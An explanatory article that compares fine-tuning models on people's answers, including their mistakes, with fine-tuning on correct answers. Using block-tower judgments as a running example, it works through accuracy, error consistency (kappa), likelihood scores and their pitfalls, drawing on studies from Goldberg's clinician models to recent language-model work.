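# Training a Model on Human Responses or on Correct Answers: Which Makes Its Judgments Match People's Better?

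## The question, the two kinds of label and how agreement is scored

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of general data. A developer pairs examples of a task with target answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. For many tasks, the targets can be either the correct answers or the answers people gave when researchers set them the same task, including their mistakes. A developer who wants a model to judge as people do must choose between the two, and the better choice is not obvious.

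Suppose a picture shows four stacked cubes, each one meter wide. At one level, the center of mass of all the cubes above is 40 centimeters to the side of the middle of the cube below. That cube's edge is 50 centimeters from its middle, so it still supports the cubes above and the tower stands, even though it looks as if it will fall. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016) showed people pictures of towers like this in *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, and most answered that the blocks would fall.

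People tend to mistake stable towers for unstable ones. On a larger set of four-block towers, half of them stable, people were right about 92.9% of the towers that fell but only 38.0% of those that stood. According to Zhang and colleagues, unstable towers don't regularly look stable. *Human causal perception in a cube-stacking task* (2025) describes the same bias in 2011 experiments with flat, lopsided shapes, in which Samuel and Kerzel found that people erred towards safety by calling barely stable objects unstable.

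If the model is to judge as people do, there is an argument for labelling that picture "falls", because that is what people say. There is also an argument for "stands", the correct answer, because people in these experiments are trying to predict what will happen, and across the whole set they are right about two times in three. A model that learned the same skill from correct labels, without any one person's lapses and guesses, might make mistakes on the same hard pictures. Only an experiment can show whether it would do that or just become good at judging towers and stop resembling people at all.

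Most reasons for wanting a model that repeats human mistakes involve predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, mention simulated patients on whom psychiatrists could practice, forecasts of how a population will respond to a new policy, and models of how students learn, which could help in designing a curriculum. A simulated student who never makes mistakes is of little use to a trainee teacher. Psychologists also want such models to test theories of the mind. Zhang and colleagues compared two accounts of how people judge towers, one in which people run a rough physics simulation in their heads and one in which they match the scene against remembered scenes. Any decent account predicts that people judge easy towers correctly, so much of the evidence for choosing between accounts comes from people's mistakes. A little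 noise in a mental simulation will often topple a carefully balanced tower but rarely prop up a falling one, which fits people's tendency to misjudge stable towers as unstable more often than the reverse.

For many other purposes, human-like error is a defect. A warehouse robot that stacks boxes must predict correctly whether the stack will hold, and most questions people ask a chatbot also call for correct answers.

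### The two kinds of label

Ground truth is the correct answer to an item, regardless of what anyone says about it. For a block tower, it is whether the tower falls. Zhang and colleagues calculate this from the positions of the blocks. A tower falls if, at any level, the center of mass of everything above lies outside the block that carries it. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, built their towers in a physics simulator and took the answer from the simulation. For a photograph of a bear, the ground truth is "bear", even if the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell.

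*When it all falls down*, a study of intuitive physics and spatial ability, defines the term differently. It also ran its towers through a physics engine, but kept only those on which more than 55% of pilot observers agreed with the engine. Its reasoning was that a simulation works from exact positions while a viewer has to estimate them, so a viewer who disagrees with the simulation may be making a sensible judgment under uncertainty rather than an error. That is a fair point, and a "mistake" about a tower, meaning a departure from the ground truth, need not be foolish. But the filter removes the towers that matter for choosing a label, such as the one with the 40-centimeter overhang. If most people agree with the engine about every tower, the two kinds of label differ only in the answers of a minority.

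Human responses are the answers people gave to the items, right or wrong. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues showed each participant a tower and asked for a yes or no answer to "Will the tower fall?" They paid a one-cent bonus per correct answer, which gave participants some reason to try, so the wrong answers are mostly misjudgments, with a few lapses of attention. Researchers may collect one response per picture or many. If they collect many, the label can be a proportion, such as "62 of 100 people said it falls", instead of a single yes or no.

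Human-response fine-tuning further trains a pretrained model with human responses as the target, while ground-truth fine-tuning uses the correct answers as the target. The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same, including the starting model, the pictures and the amount of training. In Hou's (2026) object-recognition experiments in *HumanDec*, each picture also has the same weight under both kinds of label.

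Researchers then test the model on held-out data, which were not used in training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorizing the answer for each picture. Studies differ in how closely the test data resemble the training data. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues hold out towers, some built just like the training towers and some taller or photographed in the real world. Hou holds out a whole type of image, such as sketches. Binz and colleagues hold out a tenth of the participants in each experiment they gathered, up to a hundred people per experiment. An effect of training transfers if it persists with new images, new observers or new tasks, and transfer to one of these does not guarantee transfer to the others.

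### Agreement with people and approval by people

Behavioral alignment is the similarity between a model's answers and people's answers. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a model complies with human preferences and values or does what its developers intend. In a footnote, Binz and colleagues call the two senses distinct but related. A model that says the overhanging tower will fall is aligned in the behavioral sense, because most viewers say the same, but not in the safety sense, because it misleads a user who wants the correct answer.

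Human responses to a task also differ from human ratings of a model's output. Companies that build chatbots commonly show people several outputs, ask which is better, and train the model towards the preferred ones; reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known method. People giving these ratings judge answers that a model has already produced, instead of doing the task on their own. Somebody who said "falls" could easily give the higher rating to an output that says "stands" and explains the center of mass.

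Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, put the distinction in social scientists' terms. A normative theory is about how people should act, and a descriptive one is about how they do act. In bargaining games people bluff and retaliate, but raters tend to approve of cooperative and fair outputs. Shapira and colleagues argue that training on approval therefore risks producing a model that predicts the behavior people endorse rather than how they actually behave. So training on human ratings, however many, doesn't count as human-response fine-tuning.

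### From accuracy to error consistency

These models assign a probability to each possible answer, and the researcher needs a rule, called the read-out, to turn those probabilities into a single answer. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues take whichever of "Yes" and "No" has the higher probability. Another option is to draw the answer at random according to the probabilities. The choice of rule can matter a lot. If a model gives "falls" a probability of 0.6 for every tower, taking the most probable answer produces "falls" every time, while drawing at random produces it about three times in five.

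Accuracy, the simplest score, is the share of items that an observer (a person or a model) gets right. An accuracy pattern gives this share separately for each condition or level of difficulty, such as the 38.0% for standing towers and 92.9% for falling ones. A person and a model that each misjudge three towers out of ten have the same accuracy, but they may have missed the same three towers or six different ones. The error profile, which is the set of items an observer gets wrong and the wrong answers it gives, distinguishes these cases.

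Raw agreement is how often the model and the person agree, counted item by item. When there are only two possible answers, they give the same answer exactly when both are right or both are wrong. When there are more, both can be wrong but give different answers, and the scores described next still count that as agreement.

Raw agreement can be high simply because both observers are accurate. If two observers each get 95% of the items right and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right on 90.25% of the items and both wrong on 0.25%, for a raw agreement of 90.5%.

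Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a score that corrects for this, called error consistency. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people recognize objects in the same way, since two systems can reach the same accuracy in very different ways. They applied Cohen's kappa to a record of which trials each observer got right. Kappa is a statistic from 1960 that social scientists use to measure whether two raters agree more than they would by chance. The focus on individual trials also predates the paper. In 1964 the hearing researcher David Green argued for a "molecular" psychophysics, which would predict a person's response to each single stimulus and not just averages over many.

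The calculation starts by coding every answer as right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of items on which both observers are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is what two unrelated observers with the same accuracies, p1 and p2, would reach:

expected = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Error consistency, written κ, is then

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A κ of 1 means that the two observers are right and wrong on exactly the same items, 0 means they agree no more than chance would give, and negative values mean that one tends to be right where the other is wrong. κ can reach 1 only if the two observers are equally accurate, which is one of several reasons to interpret it with care.

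For example, a person judges 100 towers and gets 70 right, while a model judges the same towers and gets 80 right. They are both right or both wrong on 74 of the towers. The rest of the table follows from these figures, and the numbers in parentheses are what chance would give.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 (56) | 8 (14) | 70 |
| Person wrong | 18 (24) | 12 (6) | 30 |
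| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. The observed agreement is 0.74, so κ = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.12 / 0.38, or about 0.32. The raw agreement of 74% is high mostly because both observers are fairly good at judging towers. κ is positive because they share 12 mistakes, where chance would give 6.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain κ with a model in which one observer copies the other's result on some fraction of the items and works independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the fraction copied. The accuracies in the table differ a little, so a κ of 0.32 corresponds only roughly to copying a third of the items.

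The table also shows why a low κ might be better if the model's job is to check the person's work. The model correctly answers 18 of the 30 questions the person got wrong. An equally accurate model whose errors were independent of the person's would get 24 of them right. Geirhos and colleagues similarly note that ensembles, groups of models that pool their answers, gain most when their members err independently.

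The name "error consistency" is slightly inaccurate, since the score counts shared successes as well as shared errors. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the name because, when observers are nearly always right, their few errors are the informative trials.

People do not agree perfectly with each other, so κ between a model and a person is usually compared with human–human agreement, the same score computed between two people. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues calculate κ for every pairing of a model with a participant and average the results. This average can be compared with the mean κ over pairs of participants.

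### Probabilities and particular mistakes

Once the read-out has turned probabilities into answers, a model that was 51% sure of "falls" looks the same as one that was 99% sure. Human-choice negative log-likelihood, or NLL, avoids this by working on the probabilities directly. For each response, the researcher looks up the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose, takes the logarithm, and flips the sign so that a low probability becomes a large penalty. The score is the average over all N responses:

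NLL = −(1/N) × Σ log p(r | x)

Here x is the item, r is the answer a person gave to it, and p(r | x) is the model's probability for that answer. Lower is better. With natural logarithms:

- Cheap: the person says "falls" and the model had put 0.9 on "falls", so the penalty is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11.
- Costly: the person says "falls" and the model had put 0.1 on "falls", so the penalty is −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30.

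The formula does not use the ground truth. For the overhanging tower, the prediction that receives the lower penalty is also incorrect.

When people disagree about an item, no model can reach an NLL of zero. Suppose 62 of 100 people say that a tower falls and 38 say that it stands. A model does best by putting 0.62 on "falls" and 0.38 on "stands", which gives an average NLL of 0.66 per response. Putting 0.5 on each is only slightly worse, at 0.69. A model that correctly puts 0.99 on "stands" averages about 2.86. NLL is therefore lowest when a model spreads its probability the way people spread their answers, and very high when the model confidently disagrees with them, even if it has good grounds.

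The scale of NLL also depends on the number of possible answers. Blind guessing gives an NLL of 0.69 with two answers and 2.77 with sixteen, so an NLL from a tower experiment cannot be compared directly with one from an object-recognition experiment. For this sort of reason, Hou compares NLL values only within a single evaluation. Binz and colleagues, whose data cover hundreds of experiments, compare two models on one experiment at a time and then average the differences.

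A tower question has only one wrong answer, but an object-recognition question has many, so it matters which mistake the model makes. In Hou's example, an observer sees a degraded picture of a bear and calls it a dog. The observer and the model both choose from sixteen categories, including bear, dog, truck and oven. If the model answers "truck", κ counts that as agreement because both are wrong about the same picture, just as it would if the model had answered "dog". Distinguishing these cases requires wrong-choice agreement, which is how often the model picks the same wrong answer as a person who erred.

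That can mean two fractions, and Hou reports both. One divides by the trials on which the model and the person are both wrong, and the other divides by all the trials on which the person is wrong. Suppose the table above described 100 degraded photographs instead of towers, and on 6 of the 12 shared errors the model chose the person's category. The first fraction is then 6 out of 12, or 50%. The second is 6 out of 30, or 20%, because the 18 photographs that the model got right now count as failures to match. The first can vary a lot from sample to sample because it uses only 12 photographs. The second uses more, but it drops whenever the model corrects a mistake that it used to share with the person.

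## What a model learns from human answers and from correct answers

Fine-tuning on labelled examples usually minimizes cross-entropy, which is the NLL formula applied to the training data and its target answers. Hou uses the same formula for both kinds of label and changes only the target. For human responses, the target is the share of observers who chose each category, and for ground truth, it is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others.

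Take one tower, and suppose that a share q of people say it falls. For a model that puts probability p on "falls", the average penalty over those people's answers is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. A model trained on human responses therefore does best by reporting the share of people who give each answer. This holds for any number of possible answers. If q(x) stands for the shares of people giving each answer to item x, and p(x) for the model's probabilities, then

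L = H(q) + KL(q, p)

H(q), the entropy, measures how much people disagree, and no model can change it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the share of people who gave each answer, and it is zero only when the two match exactly.

With ground truth, q is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. The penalty is then −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and it keeps shrinking as p approaches 1. The ideal model is therefore certain of the correct answer, however many people misjudge the tower.

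Human responses also show which mistakes people make. Hou splits the cross-entropy into one part for how often observers get an image right and another for which wrong categories they choose, weighted by how often they err. Suppose 60% of observers call a blurred bear a bear, 30% call it a dog and 10% call it a cat. Training on their responses rewards a model for putting three times as much probability on "dog" as on "cat". With correct labels, the second part is zero, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong categories. A model trained on correct labels may still favor "dog" over "truck" because bears look more like dogs than trucks, but it learns this from the images, not from people's mistakes.

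If we take each model's most probable answer, the ideal human-trained model gives the most popular answer and the ideal truth-trained model gives the correct one. On a two-answer task, the two models differ only where most people are wrong. They would hardly ever differ on the filtered towers of *When it all falls down*. With more than two possible answers, the models can agree even where most people are wrong. If the correct answer is "bear" and 40% of people say "bear", 30% "dog" and 30% "cat", both models answer "bear".

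### One hundred towers

Suppose a test has 100 towers and people answer independently of each other. On 50 of the towers, 90% of people are right. On another 30, 60% are right, and on the last 20, which look like the overhanging tower, only 30% are right. The average person gets 45 + 18 + 6 = 69 towers right.

The ideal truth-trained model gets all 100 right, so it agrees with a randomly chosen person whenever that person is right, which is 69% of the time. Its κ is 0 because this is the same agreement expected from the two accuracies, since the model makes no errors that a person could share.

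If the human-trained model gives the most probable answer, it is right about the first 80 towers and wrong about the last 20. It agrees with a random person on 45 + 18 + 14 = 77 towers, and both are wrong about 14 of these. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.31 = 0.614, so κ is 0.156 / 0.386, or about 0.40.

The same model, with the same weights, can instead draw its answers at random according to their probabilities. On a tower that 90% of people judge correctly, the model and the person are then both right with probability 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.01, so they agree with probability 0.82. Over all the towers, the expected number of agreements is 50 × 0.82 + 30 × 0.52 + 20 × 0.58 = 68.2. Accuracy falls to 0.69 and κ to about 0.26.

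| | Accuracy | Agreement with a random person | κ | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-trained | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Human-trained, most probable answer | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Human-trained, answer drawn at random | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

Both human-trained rows have the same NLL because it is computed from the probabilities before any read-out. That NLL, 0.49, is the entropy of people's answers and the lowest any model can reach on these towers. A truth-trained model that put a probability of exactly 1 on every correct answer would have an infinite NLL, since people sometimes choose the answer to which it gave 0. At 0.99, its NLL would be 1.43. The table instead uses one constant confidence for all towers, set to people's average accuracy of 0.69, which minimizes the model's NLL at 0.62. In practice, researchers make a similar correction by fitting a temperature, a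 number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Hou fits one to human responses in the validation data before computing NLL.

The truth-trained model has the highest accuracy but the lowest κ. Its raw agreement with people is 69%, slightly above the 68.2% of the human-trained model that samples its answers, even though that model gives each answer as often as people do. A reader who compared only these two percentages would conclude that training on correct labels had made the model more human-like.

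Two people chosen at random would also agree on 68.2% of the towers, with a κ of 0.26, because drawing from people's answers amounts to asking another person. The model that takes the most probable answer agrees with a person better than a second person does. It is therefore good for guessing what one unknown person will say, but it would be bad for simulating a class of students, since all the simulated students would give the same answer to any given question.

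A developer with several answers per tower could also train on the majority answer alone. In this example, the ideal model would then give the same answers as the human-trained model with the most-probable read-out, but with far too much confidence. Even at its best constant confidence, its NLL would be 0.54. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, compared the two approaches in a simplified mathematical model of labelling. Only training on every individual label produced probabilities that matched the labelers' actual rates. Training on majority votes was more robust when the statistical model misdescribed how labelers answer.

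### Averaging out errors

The human-trained model judges 80 towers correctly, compared with 69 for the average person, even though some of its training labels were wrong and unmarked. The model does better overall because it gives the most probable answer, which is the one most people give. It gets 5 more towers right than the average person in the easy group and 12 more in the middle group, where most people judge each tower correctly. It gets 6 fewer right in the hard group, where most people are wrong.

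Averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones. If 50 of the towers were easy and the other 50 hard, the average person would get 60 right and the model only 50.

Psychologists knew by 1970 that a model trained on a person's judgments can be more accurate than that person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed ratings that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. They had looked at the personality-test scores of 861 psychiatric patients and rated each patient from least to most psychotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted the clinician's ratings from the patients' 11 scores. He didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the equations, so this was a simple form of training on human responses. For 86% of the clinicians, the equation's ratings correlated better with the diagnoses than the clinician's own ratings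 did. The typical improvement was small, from 0.28 to 0.31.

Goldberg's explanation was that clinicians get tired, bored or distracted and don't always rate the same profile in the same way, whereas an equation does. The equation keeps a clinician's general policy and drops the noise. It also drops any valid insight that a weighted sum cannot express, and Goldberg set the two effects against each other in a formula:

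gain = G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

All four letters stand for correlations. Re measures how well a linear equation can predict the diagnoses, and Rs measures how well one can predict the clinician's judgments. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, and C is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the accuracy the typical clinician loses through inconsistency, about 0.07. The second is the accuracy the clinician gains from non-linear insight, about 0.05. The difference is the small gain Goldberg observed.

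Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, and the average correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, better than the typical equation. Fitting an equation to the average didn't improve accuracy, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. An equation fitted to the diagnoses themselves was much more accurate, with a correlation of 0.46.

This method, which psychologists call judgmental bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical resampling technique), also does not remove mistakes that the judges share. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser (1965) that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, an equation that simulates them will also weight that information wrongly. The hard towers are an example of this.

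Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, questioned whether the equations had captured the experts' skill. If they had, they should predict better than equations with random weights. Dawes and Corrigan generated 10,000 random equations for each of five tasks, fixing only whether a higher score should raise or lower the prediction. On average these did about as well as the equations fitted to the judges, and equations that gave every score the same weight beat both on all five tasks. On Goldberg's task the correlations were 0.30 for random weights, 0.31 for the judges' weights and 0.34 for equal weights. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how people weigh cues. The model may outperform the people it imitates because it is consistent and roughly right about which cues matter.

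The gain has held up fairly well. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies and found that the equation was more accurate than the judge on 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. In one task, similar to the tower problem, 75 students predicted how objects would move, and the equations fitted to their answers did better than the students by 0.10. The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts includes zero. Kaufmann and Wittmann don't regard this as clear evidence that expertise makes the difference, though experts' answers may contain less noise to remove.

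### Outperforming the experts in the training data

The same reasoning applies to models that generate text or chess moves. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) considered a model trained on examples that each come from a randomly chosen expert. The ideal cross-entropy model outputs the average of the experts' distributions. If it samples its answers from that average, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best expert. Lowering the temperature can change this, because it shifts probability towards the answers that are already most probable. In the usual definition, a temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 into about 0.69 and 0.31. At temperatures near 0, the model almost always gives the most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote of the experts.

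They tested this on games from the chess site Lichess, training each model only on players below a certain rating. The models saw the moves and the result but never the board or the rules. With the temperature close to 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to near 0 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The chance of winning improved by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes blunders that individual players make at critical moments.

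The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that these players' moves vary too little, so a vote cancels fewer individual mistakes. They measured less variety in those games, but only in positions common enough to compare, and three sets of games are not many to base an explanation on.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, had more control over the errors because they invented the facts and the experts. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held randomly chosen wrong beliefs about the rest. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text from 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts. The model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it took the most probable answer. When models in these experiments instead sampled answers according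 to their probabilities (temperature 1), they stayed close to the experts' level.

A vote can pick the correct answer even when four in five voters are wrong, because their wrong beliefs are scattered over many different answers and the correct one remains the most common. A tower question has only one wrong answer, so all the errors fall on it, and when 30% of people are right, the vote is always wrong.

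Abreu and colleagues accept that real people often share misconceptions, but they point to a second way a model can outdo the people it imitates. Experts tend to write about what they know. If lawyers write most of the text about law, correct statements can dominate the training data even where most people would get the law wrong. That helps a model trained on internet text, but it probably does little for one trained on an experiment in which the researcher decides who judges which tower.

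### One answer per item, few items and weak models

The 100-tower example assumed that the model could learn the share of people giving each answer. Often each tower has only one answer, so there is no majority to take. *REALM* (2026) calls aggregation undefined in that case and describes a method that instead estimates each labeler's reliability during training.

The target of training is still the same, however, because a single answer is a random draw from the answers people would give. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the model reports the share of people who would give each answer. The model has to estimate those shares by pooling similar towers. Suppose the 30 towers of middling difficulty all fall and look alike, and 18 of them have the label "falls" and 12 "stands". A model that treats them as one kind of tower learns to give "falls" a probability of 0.6. Its most probable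 answer is then right for all 30. This is one way that training on one human answer per picture can raise accuracy, as Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found it did for block towers. A model that memorizes each label instead learns the 12 wrong labels too, and what it memorizes doesn't help it judge new towers.

In the mathematical model of Cheng and colleagues, the error shrinks with the total number of labels once there are enough items. A trained model should therefore learn about as much from 1,000 towers with one answer each as from 100 towers with ten answers each. This assumes that the labelers' errors are independent and that the trained model can represent how they answer.

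The mistakes that survive the pooling depend on the model as well as on people. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, studied mathematical models of students and their flawed supervisors. The student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 6 when it can represent the largest errors and 3 when it can't. The proofs cover linear learners, not fine-tuned neural networks, but the idea fits the towers well. Because an overhang is visible, a model can learn people's tendency to say that an overhanging tower will fall, whereas nothing in the picture predicts a participant's lapse of attention.

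Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared such regular errors with random ones. They fine-tuned a small model that sorts messages, for example by choosing a department for a support ticket, after replacing about 20% of its training labels with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points when the wrong labels were random, and by 7.4 points when each was the option most easily confused with the correct one. Each result comes from a single training run on data written by a language model. Khan and Misri also used the test items to decide which options were confusable, which may exaggerate the difference.

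With few items, even independent errors may not cancel. If 60% of people would judge a certain kind of tower correctly and the training data contain five answers about such towers, there is a 32% chance that most of those answers are wrong. With 30 answers the chance is still about 10%. Goldberg also found worse results with less data. On the 200 patients from one hospital, equations fitted to all 200 beat every one of the 29 clinicians, but equations fitted to 33 patients and tested on the others won only 62% of their comparisons with clinicians. Small training sets also make results less repeatable. With 564 examples, two of Khan and Misri's runs with different random seeds ended 2.3 points apart, while four runs on the full 2,818 examples differed by only about 0.1 points. Researchers comparing human and correct labels on a small training set could easily mistake a 2.3-point difference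 between seeds for an effect of the labels.

The length of training also matters. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyzed a simple image network trained on the labels of a weaker one. When data were plentiful, the stronger network corrected some of the weaker one's errors early in training, but further training could make it worse again. When data were scarce, overfitting the labels was harmless or harmful depending on the number of examples.

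A model's pretraining can also make up for poor labels. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) show mathematically that a student can learn the easy features of a task from a weak teacher and get the harder ones from its pretraining. A pretrained model that outperforms the people whose answers it learned from may therefore be drawing on its pretraining as well as averaging out their errors.

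A weak model may learn much less than the ideal one. If it can't make out the tower at all, the most it can learn from human responses is how often people say "falls". If half of the towers are stable and people are as accurate as Zhang, Wu and colleagues reported, people say "falls" about 77% of the time, so the model would report 0.77 for every tower.

Weakness also affects how well the truth-trained model matches people. Suppose it gets 48 of the 50 easy towers right, 24 of the 30 middling ones and 10 of the 20 hard ones. Its accuracy is 0.82, it agrees with a random person on 70.2 towers, and its κ is about 0.21, close to the 0.26 between two people. Although it was not trained on human responses, it resembles people because it makes more mistakes on the towers that are hard for them. Better training on correct answers would reduce the resemblance.

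## How scores of agreement with human errors mislead

Some of that lost resemblance would come from the formula for κ. A model that makes very few errors can't share many of a person's errors, even if the person also misjudges every tower the model gets wrong. This matters when choosing between the two kinds of label because the two trained models will often differ in accuracy as well as in which towers they misjudge.

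### Unequal accuracy

Suppose a person judges 70 of 100 towers correctly and a model judges 95 correctly. They agree most if the person also misjudges the five towers that the model misjudges. The person still makes 25 errors that the model doesn't, so they are both right or both wrong on only 75 towers. The expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, so the highest κ that any model with 95% accuracy can reach with this person is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22.

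Geirhos and colleagues derived limits of this kind when they introduced the score. If p1 is the lower of the two accuracies and p2 the higher, the highest possible value is

κmax = 2·p1·(1 − p2) / (p1 + p2 − 2·p1·p2)

For a person who is right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 |
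| 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

Klein and colleagues prove the last row in general. If one observer is perfect, κ is 0 however accurate or inaccurate the other is. (If both are perfect, the formula divides by zero and κ has no value.)

A κ of 0.22 can therefore describe very different models. One model judges 95% of the towers correctly, and the person shares every error it makes. Another judges 70% correctly. It matches the person's results on about a fifth of the towers, as if it had copied the answers there, and its errors on the rest are independent of the person's. The first model's errors match the person's as closely as its accuracy allows, while the second's could match much more closely at the same accuracy.

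People usually have similar accuracies, so this limit affects comparisons between people less than comparisons between people and models. Klein and colleagues plotted both kinds of comparison for model-vs-human, a 2021 benchmark in which people and image-recognition models sorted distorted photographs into sixteen categories. In many conditions the models' accuracy was so far from people's that κ had to be low. Some of the gap between human–human and model–human agreement therefore comes from the difference in accuracy, regardless of which images each observer got wrong.

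The limit doesn't explain every low score. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects that ten people had also classified. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the average person, who got 72% right, but 30 of those 34 had a lower κ with people than people had with each other. Athreya and Malladi argue that this can't be an artifact of the measure, because accuracy leaves κ free to vary. That claim is too strong, but their result mostly holds. The image model SigLIP classified about 84% of the silhouettes correctly, which would have allowed a κ of about 0.66 with a person of average accuracy, but it scored 0.37.

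Accuracy may also explain part of the gain reported in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026). Blurring the benchmark's images before showing them to a model raised its average κ with people from 0.28 to 0.37. The researchers explain that people, who saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, also miss the fine detail that blurring removes. But blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average. If we treat these averages as a single test, the highest κ that the two accuracies allow rose from 0.84 to 1. A model that stayed at the same fraction of that limit would have gone from 0.28 to about 0.33 from the change in accuracy alone. This estimate is rough, since the benchmark averages over dozens of conditions, but Wolff and colleagues also say that the drop in accuracy may be necessary for the gain.

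The simplest remedy is to report both accuracies next to κ, along with the highest κ they allow. The person and model in the first worked example, with accuracies of 0.7 and 0.8, had a κ of 0.32 out of a possible 0.74. Dividing κ by its maximum gives 0.43, which is easier to compare across models. But this ratio becomes unreliable when a model makes few errors. If the person shares four of the five errors made by the model with 95% accuracy, instead of all five, κ falls from 0.22 to 0.16.

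### What share of the answers would a model have to copy?

In Klein and colleagues' copying model, κ equals the fraction of results copied only if the two observers are equally accurate. Otherwise, κ equals that fraction multiplied by a correction factor f. If the model copies from the person, whose accuracy is p, and the model's own overall accuracy is m, then

f = 2·p·(1 − p) / (p + m − 2·p·m)

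If the person's accuracy is 0.7 and the model's is 0.8, f is 0.42 / 0.38, or about 1.11, so a κ of 0.32 corresponds to the model copying 29% of the person's results. If the person copies from the model instead, f is about 0.84 and the share is 38%. Neither actually copies the other, so there is no reason to prefer one figure, and κ corresponds only loosely to a share of copied results.

The factor is exactly 1 when the person is right half the time, whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing items that people get right about half the time, so that κ can be read directly as the share the model copied. This doesn't remove the limit, however. A model that is 95% correct makes only five errors per hundred items, and half of what it copies from such a person will be errors, so it can copy at most 10% of that person's results. The advice also suits a task with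 sixteen categories better than a two-answer tower test, because being right half the time is far better than guessing on the first but no better than guessing on the second.

### Too few trials

κ is also noisy, because it depends on a fairly small number of errors. Geirhos and colleagues had 160 line drawings in one of their experiments. An observer who is right three times in four makes only 40 errors on a test of that size.

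Researchers simulated 100,000 experiments of 160 trials with independent observers to see how large κ can get by chance. For two equally accurate observers, κ falls within about 0.15 of zero in 95% of such experiments, according to the usual approximation (1.96 divided by the square root of the number of trials). A κ of 0.1 on 160 trials is therefore weak evidence of agreement beyond chance.

Comparing two models also requires an estimate of the uncertainty in each κ. Klein and colleagues get this by bootstrapping. They randomly draw as many items as the test contains, with replacement, keeping both observers' results for each item together, and recalculate κ. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the values as the confidence interval.

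In their simulations, where the true κ was 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 benchmark. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so 1,000 trials would reduce it to about 0.13. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and accuracy of around 75% and no more than 90%.

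Very accurate observers cause an additional problem in small tests. An observer who is right 95% of the time makes no errors in about 13% of 40-trial samples, and κ is 0 in each of these, which lowers the estimate.

Aiming for 75% conflicts with the advice to choose items that people get right half the time, but it distorts κ only slightly. If people are right 75% of the time and the model 85%, f is 1.15, so κ overstates the copied share by 15%.

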